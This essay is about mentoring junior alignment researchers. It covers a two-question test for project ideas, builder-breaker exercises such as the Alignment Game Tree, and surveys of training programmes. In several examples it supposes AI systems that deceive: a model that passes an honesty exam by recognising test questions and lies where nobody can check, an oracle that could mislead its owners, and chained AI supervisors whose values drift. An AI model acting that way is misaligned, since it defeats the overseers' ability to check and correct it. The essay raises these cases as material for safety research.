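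Ngo's main example is RLHF. Researchers at OpenAI who cared about alignment developed it for language models, partly as a step towards better ways of supervising AI. It also made the models far more pleasant to use. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, let a model look things up online, and Ngo remembers a colleague defending it as alignment work because it would make models more honest. ChatGPT grew out of both projects, and its success brought many billions of dollars into AI.

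Christiano, who worked on RLHF, disputes how much difference it made. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo isn't convinced and cites the comparison with GPT-3, but notes researcher Beth Barnes's caution that the smaller model had probably learned to please those particular raters. He doesn't claim to be confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. He concludes more firmly that people who keep achieving the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power.

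Ngo's history of RLHF complicates the claim that the test is too strict. RLHF fails both of the mentor's questions, so a mentor who used the test in 2017 would have rejected it, and if Ngo is right, the world might have had more time to prepare. But the mentor would have rejected it for the wrong reason. Ngo objects to RLHF because its success as a product sped up AI, not because it fails on a deceptive or much more capable model. A method that passed both questions could speed up AI just as much.

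A reviewer therefore needs to ask separately who else would want the result. The hypothetical honesty project is uncomfortably similar to WebGPT, since a chatbot that gives fewer false answers is also a better product. One student's method would barely affect how fast AI advances, but Ngo recommends choosing as if many other people would make the same choice.

Ngo's essay supports the test only in part. He thinks the field went wrong partly by justifying research through its expected consequences, because there are so many possible futures that anyone can find one in which their favourite project helps. A student can do the same with a mentor's two scenarios. Ngo would rather support people of integrity who aim at deep scientific understanding, which is close to the general science that the test undervalues. He also wants researchers to state the beliefs their decisions depend on and to admit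 publicly when those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

A commenter described the harm this can do to a research group. At a retreat in early 2023, the commenter's group discussed how models could do more with written notes and better surrounding software. They saw that this would advance capabilities, so they didn't write it up. They got almost no credit for holding back and had trouble keeping people and raising money.

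### How to spot a wrong rejection

A reviewer who is about to turn a project down can look for these signs:

- The objection would apply to every project in the area, including ones the reviewer likes. "The model might do something nobody thought of" is always true.
- The student could test the objection in a fraction of the project's time, and nobody has suggested doing so.
- The reviewer is attacking a larger claim than the one the student wrote down.
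- The objection is about a model that would arrive after the work has paid off.
- The reviewer has gone from "this is hard" to "this is impossible" without an argument for the second.
- The reviewer can't name any result that would change the verdict, and hears every reply as a rationalization.
- The only objections left are small technical ones. Demski considers this good news, because a breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have produced a simpler counterexample.

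A particularly common mistake with the capability question is to confuse having to get alignment right on the first try that really matters with being unable to learn from the tries before it. One reader of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* accepted that the first may be true but denied the second. A reviewer who rejects an experiment because "we only get one chance" has probably made this mistake.

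None of these signs proves that a project is good. The student may still be flinching like Carol, and something else may be a better use of the three months. The reviewer should name that alternative, because a student who gives up a modest project and spends the three months looking for a better one has gained nothing from the rejection.

Mentors could also keep the proposals they reject, with a sentence explaining why, and check a year later whether somebody else did the work. If the work helped someone, the mentor can see which objection was wrong.

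## Teaching junior researchers to use the test on their own ideas

A mentor who sees a student once a week hears only a few of the student's ideas, so the student has to judge the rest alone. A list of questions isn't enough, because beginners usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The mentors who have written about teaching this skill mostly teach it through practice. Students attack a safety plan, repair it and attack it again until they can predict the next objection.

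In summer 2022, Wentworth also had his MATS students practise predicting his own objections. They spent two days on this, which he called "train a shoulder John", and a third day doing the same for Yudkowsky. He hoped that thinking of an objection as John's would help students keep it separate from their own opinions. It seems to have worked with at least one participant, who several times answered Wentworth's objections by saying that the imaginary John had already raised them. Wentworth found the exercise demanding and doesn't think most groups should copy it. A commenter worried that too many researchers already consult an imaginary Yudkowsky and end up thinking in a crude version of his terms.

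### The Alignment Game Tree

Another of his exercises is easier to copy. Wentworth (2022), in *MATS Models*, describes the Alignment Game Tree as a game between humanity and nature:

1. Someone lists as many strategies for making AI safe as they can.
2. Under each strategy, the others write how it would fail.
3. The first person adds a repair under each failure, the others write how the repair would fail, and so on.
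4. Where a branch depends on an assumption about the world, the players go through the evidence for and against it.
5. When the tree gets unmanageable, they look for failures that turn up on many branches.

The first time, about 15 people did this in one shared document. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many of the participants complained. By late that year he was using groups of two or three, according to a participant's day-by-day record, *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. In the fifth week, after reading about obstacles other people had found, the groups played a second round and asked which failures kept coming back. Wentworth calls these "taut constraints" and thinks researchers should work on them directly.

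His reason for the exercise is that newcomers waste years on dead ends because the recurring obstacles are hard to see from the start. He, Christiano and Garrabrant began in very different places but all ended up working on ontology identification, roughly the problem of locating human concepts inside an AI that divides up the world in its own way. Christiano got there within months of starting to work as both builder and breaker.

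One surviving worksheet, *Alignment Game Tree*, contains a plan for an AI that works for only five minutes at a time with limited resources. The breaker replies that the AI could hand the job to another five-minute AI, in an endless chain, or to an AI with no limits. The builder offers three repairs: ban successors, box the AI in so that its computing power really is limited, or make it care about finishing within five minutes. The first needs an exact definition of a successor. The third needs a definition of this kind of caring, which the breaker says may be as hard as aligning the AI in the first place, the problem the plan had seemed to avoid.

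Another branch raises both of the mentor's worries. The builder suggests that a group of clever people can understand an AI slightly smarter than any one of them, that a group of those AIs can supervise the next one up, and so on. The breaker asks about a sharp left turn, and the players accept that one would break the plan. They then suppose that progress is slow, and the breaker suggests that the AI's values might shift so slightly at each step that no check catches the change. The builder hopes that AIs close enough to human values will want to stay there. The branch ends with the breaker asking how anyone knows that, and why each AI wouldn't align itself with its immediate supervisors instead.

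The players noted that the first objection holds only under a sharp left turn, and students should copy this practice. It lets someone who thinks sudden jumps are unlikely see at once which objection is left.

### Breaking and repairing one plan

*An Exercise to Build Intuitions on AGI Risk* (Langosco, 2023) describes a similar exercise that stays with a single plan. In the builder phase, the participant writes a plausible story about how humanity avoids a catastrophe from AI. The story can be about politics as well as technology. In the breaker phase, they add detail until they find a flaw, then repair the plan or start again. Participants have to rely on their own understanding, even if cleverer people disagree.

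Langosco's example is an oracle, an AI that only makes predictions. The builder argues that it would be valuable and, having no aims of its own, would have no reason to act against people. The breaker asks what anyone would do with it. If, six months later, a rival company builds an AI that does act in the world, that AI could still cause the catastrophe, even if the oracle is safe.

The repair is to train the oracle to predict whether a research programme would have catastrophic consequences and what would happen if someone talked to a particular person about stopping it. The oracle could then warn its owners about the rival's programme and help them find a way to persuade the rival to stop.

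Langosco's example stops there, but asking the mentor's two questions about the repaired oracle reveals new risks. The first oracle was supposed to be safe because it had no part in influencing anybody, whereas the repaired one helps choose what people say to a rival company. If it were lying, it could exaggerate one danger and hide another, and nobody can easily check a forecast of a disaster that the warning prevented. If it became far more capable, its owners might no longer be able to tell good advice from advice that merely persuaded them. A student should therefore ask both questions again after every repair.

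Beginners often get stuck at the breaker's first move because they either can't imagine what a superintelligence would do or imagine it could do anything. A commenter on Langosco's exercise suggests starting with an ordinary human adversary. If no human could break the plan, the student can give the adversary more abilities, such as making ten copies of itself, thinking ten times as fast and writing code with superhuman accuracy.

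For the invented honesty project, the adversary could be a dishonest employee who wants to keep misleading customers about one drug but first has to pass a 1,000-question exam. Most people see immediately that the employee would pass the exam and then go back to misleading customers. Ten fast copies of the employee could also take over checking the answers. A human adversary is less useful for imagining a model that thinks in concepts people don't have, but students rarely need to imagine such a model to find the first flaw.

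Soares has proposed a narrower game. An attacker names a way a trained model might misbehave after release, and a defender names something in the training data that would have exposed it. The attacker then has to think of a subtler model. The attacker wins if the defender has to invent exotic and unlikely training data. The defender wins if the attacker has to assume the model learned unnatural concepts, or if the misbehaviour comes only after the model has been used to make the world safe.

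With the honesty recipe, the attacker might start with a model that lies only when a question sounds like a customer's. The defender adds training questions worded like customers' questions. The attacker then switches to a model that lies only about things nobody can check. The attacker wins because the defender would need training questions about those things with known answers, and no such questions exist. The attacker took two moves to reach the assumption the student had left blank in the original proposal.

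### "What do you think of this idea?"

People regularly ask Wentworth this about their research ideas. He has written down five principles that he thinks capture about 80% of his answer:

- Work on the hard parts of the problem instead of looking for clever ways to avoid them.
- Have an intuitive story about what you expect to find, even if it turns out to be wrong.
- Make the vague concepts in that story definite enough to measure or prove things about.
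- Find out which concepts describe the system instead of assuming them.
- Look inside the model as well as at its behaviour.

He considers the first the most important for new researchers. In his experience, they usually avoid the hard parts, as the imaginary Carol did, most often by leaving them to a future AI. He finds bad ideas useful mainly because their failures show where the hard parts are.

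This standard is stricter than the two-question test. A law on reporting security incidents passes the lying question, but it does nothing about the parts Wentworth considers hard, such as understanding what goes on inside a model. The honesty project does badly on both, although its error rate is at least definite.

One commenter asked what happens if a hard part is impossible. The commenter suggested trying to prove that it is, since in computer science an impossibility result often means only that researchers need to state the problem differently. For a stuck student, attempting such a proof is better than going back to an easier topic.

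Another commenter agreed that people avoid hard problems but thought it would be a mistake to send everyone to work on them. Workarounds can add layers of protection. For example, developers could align several AIs by different methods and check whether their outputs agree. How much this helps depends on whether the methods fail for different reasons. If three methods each have a 20% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three fail 0.8% of the time. If they share a flaw, all three could fail close to 20% of the time. Wentworth would presumably call the shared flaw the hard part.

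### Facing the core problem

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that students should face the central problem from the beginning. That problem is how to design a generally capable AI that does what people would want. He worked on it for about a decade. He thinks it may be harder than anything humanity has ever done, and that nobody is close to knowing how to do it.

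He recommends that newcomers play builder and breaker mainly on complete proposals, because people who work on one component don't learn to notice shell games, where the difficulty always seems to be in some other part of the plan. A newcomer should break about five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two and break those. He thinks people should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, and ranks it among his most important advice. After each failure, they should try out a sweeping conclusion, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then argue against it.

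Benson-Tilsen says that he wrote the advice quickly and without justification, and that he has mentored people "with unknown success". He is also pessimistic about most current work. He compares solving alignment to reaching the moon with ancient Greek technology, and thinks current research mostly resembles drawing nicer sketches of the moon. He compares theoretical work on agents to mathematicians amusing themselves, which eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time. He guesses that a faster way exists but doesn't know what it is, which gives little help to a mentor whose student needs a project soon.

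But one part of his advice would help any student. He warns that work on the core problem attracts less funding and fewer collaborators, and says it's fine to decide against it for those reasons. He would much rather people admit this than take a related job and convince themselves that it addresses the hard part. A student should be able to answer the mentor's questions with "no, it wouldn't help, and I still think it's worth three months", and students will stop giving that answer if mentors punish them for it.

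### When to ask

Applying the test on the day a student has an idea can destroy the idea. Wentworth learned from Soares that turning a vague intuition into a rigorous argument takes at most two people, and that the second should only help the first explain. The helper should repeat the idea back and keep asking for examples, even to the point of being annoying, because Wentworth says almost nobody in his workshops asked for them often enough. The helper shouldn't suggest ways the idea could fail, because a listener can easily replace a half-formed idea with a different one.

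There's also a case for using the test early. Benson-Tilsen wants researchers to question their main assumptions as soon as possible, because a wrong assumption hides a whole area of possible work for as long as they believe it. Adam Shimi reached a similar view after running Refine, a 2022 programme for new alignment theorists. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he says he wishes he had started by having participants find as many flaws as possible in models of alignment.

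These views are compatible if students practise the test on other people's plans from the first week but don't apply it to their own new ideas until they can state them. Benson-Tilsen himself warns against crushing "butterfly ideas".

The best time to test a student's own project is probably after they have written down the claim and before they commit months to it, when the plan is specific enough to find flaws in and still easy to change. The participant who kept the record of Wentworth's programme got feedback on his plan in the last week, and thought the session would have been more valuable if the plan had been more concrete.

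First results are a good reason to apply the test again. If 78% of the answers about the drug are still false after the honesty recipe, nobody needs to argue about what a lying model might do. By then, though, the student has put in a month's work and wants to continue. The mentor can make the decision easier by agreeing with the student beforehand which result would end the project and which would only narrow its claim.

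### How novices misuse the questions

Some students abandon every idea they test, because a breaker can nearly always find one more objection. If nobody can repair a plan, Langosco's instructions are to congratulate yourself and start again with a new idea. That works for a practice plan, but a student who treats every real project this way will never finish one. Wentworth worries about this less than most people would. He suggests that programmes count how often participants switch projects as a rough sign that they are learning, though he warns that the count would lose its meaning if people aimed for it.

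One of Wentworth's readers complained that people reject ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when they should reject them for being guaranteed to fail. Wentworth replied that surprises are certain in a new field, so a plan that breaks at the first surprise will fail. He thinks an objection matters more when it represents a broader class of failures. Before dropping a project, students can check how broad the objection to it is. In the honesty project, a student can deal with a memorised answer to question 417 by deleting the question, but the model's ability to recognise test questions affects every score.

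Other students wait for the mentor's verdict. AFFINE, a month-long alignment seminar in spring 2026, told participants that nobody would judge them on output. According to its retrospective, the participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Things improved when the organisers told them the goal.

Deference can also preserve a mentor's mistakes. A commenter pointed out that the most useful newcomer might be one who sees that a standard objection is wrong, and that it is easier to question a dismissal in writing than in conversation with the mentor who made it. Wentworth agreed that these exercises work best among peers, and said he gives his students little direct feedback so that they don't come to rely on his judgment. Benson-Tilsen advises mentors not to tell a student whose opinion to adopt on a key question, because that teaches the student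 to adopt someone else's opinion. A mentor can also ask the student to write down a verdict and reasons first, and then discuss only the reasons.

### Answers that only sound right

The hardest students to catch are those who have learned what a good answer sounds like. They lead mentors to approve work that wouldn't help.

A theory can pass both questions by being too vague to fail. In the *Alignment Game Tree* worksheet, the builder proposes to define agency mathematically, and someone asks whether this would also define deception. The answer is that a definition of agency "will reveal ideas about deception". That may be true, but no result could contradict it. Wentworth saw something similar when his students tried to turn intuitions into conjectures. Many formalized a concept without saying what followed from it, so they had no claim. A mentor can ask what the theory rules out.

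Students can also make a project pass the test by giving a doubtful assumption a conveniently high probability. Someone who runs workshops on planning gave three junior alignment researchers levels of a puzzle game, Baba Is You, and asked them to plan a whole solution before moving. Each decided that the level was impossible unless some questionable assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When the plan failed, they found another assumption and gave it about 70% too. All nine guesses were wrong. If each guess had an independent 70% chance of being right, all nine would be wrong about once in 50,000 attempts.

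The researchers had some excuse, because a puzzle has a solution, which makes the only route that seems open more likely to be right. A research problem may not have a solution. To avoid believing an assumption just because the project depends on it, a student could estimate how likely each assumption is before working out how likely the project needs it to be.

The easiest way to make a project seem to pass the test is to describe it in new words. Suppose the student with the honesty recipe comes back with the title "Training Away Strategic Deception" and a paragraph about instilling a robust disposition towards truth, but the recipe and the 1,000 questions haven't changed. The mentor asks which step would still work if the model knew that the questions were a test.

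Suppose a student says the training in their proposal matters because it changes the model's disposition and not just its answers. The mentor asks how a model without that disposition would score, and the student says it would probably score about the same if it knew it was being tested. The mentor then asks which number in the results would be different. The student checks the plan and finds none, but says a number might differ if someone hid a lie in a copy of the model without telling the student what the lie was about. The mentor suggests adding that test and removing the claim about disposition.

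The student was probably sincere. Applicants do better when they show a clear link to catastrophic risk, and the word "disposition" sounds like one. Before the meeting, a mentor can check whether the link is real by crossing out every mention of deception in the proposal and seeing whether any step of the work changes.

### Do the exercises work?

No published study seems to have tested whether any of these exercises improves people's later research. Wentworth wrote that he had no idea whether his workshops teach lasting skills, only that people reported getting a lot out of doing each one once. He tentatively thought the summer 2022 programme had shortened the typical participant's path to useful work by about three years. But he was judging his own students' ideas after they had spent two days learning to predict his judgments.

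The retrospectives from other programmes don't settle it either. Refine aimed to produce researchers with radically new agendas, and by Shimi's count none of its five participants met that target, although all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Shimi wishes the hole-poking had started earlier, but he is guessing that this would have helped. AFFINE's participants rated the seminar's effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10, but its organisers say they can't measure whether people thought freely, which is what they most wanted. They plan to add builder-breaker workshops next time. In a funding request, AFFINE also proposed to study Wentworth's programme and try out workshops to see their effects.

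MATS has surveyed its alumni about the programme as a whole, but the results don't show whether practice at breaking plans helped them. In 2024, 72 people responded, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, which include the one where Wentworth introduced the Game Tree. Of these respondents, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable element, and 8% said MATS had made a publication's quality "much higher". In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, the most common answer to what had made the difference was better research or technical skill (32 people), just ahead of a stronger résumé (30).

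MATS takes about 120 people at a time, so it could test whether the exercises help by giving them to a random half and having reviewers who don't know which half is which rate everyone's work. With 60 people in each group, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, which is a large effect to expect from a few afternoons of exercises. The reviewers would also have to rate research from a year or two later, because scores for MATS research plans have barely predicted later publications. The other half would have to go without the exercises until then.
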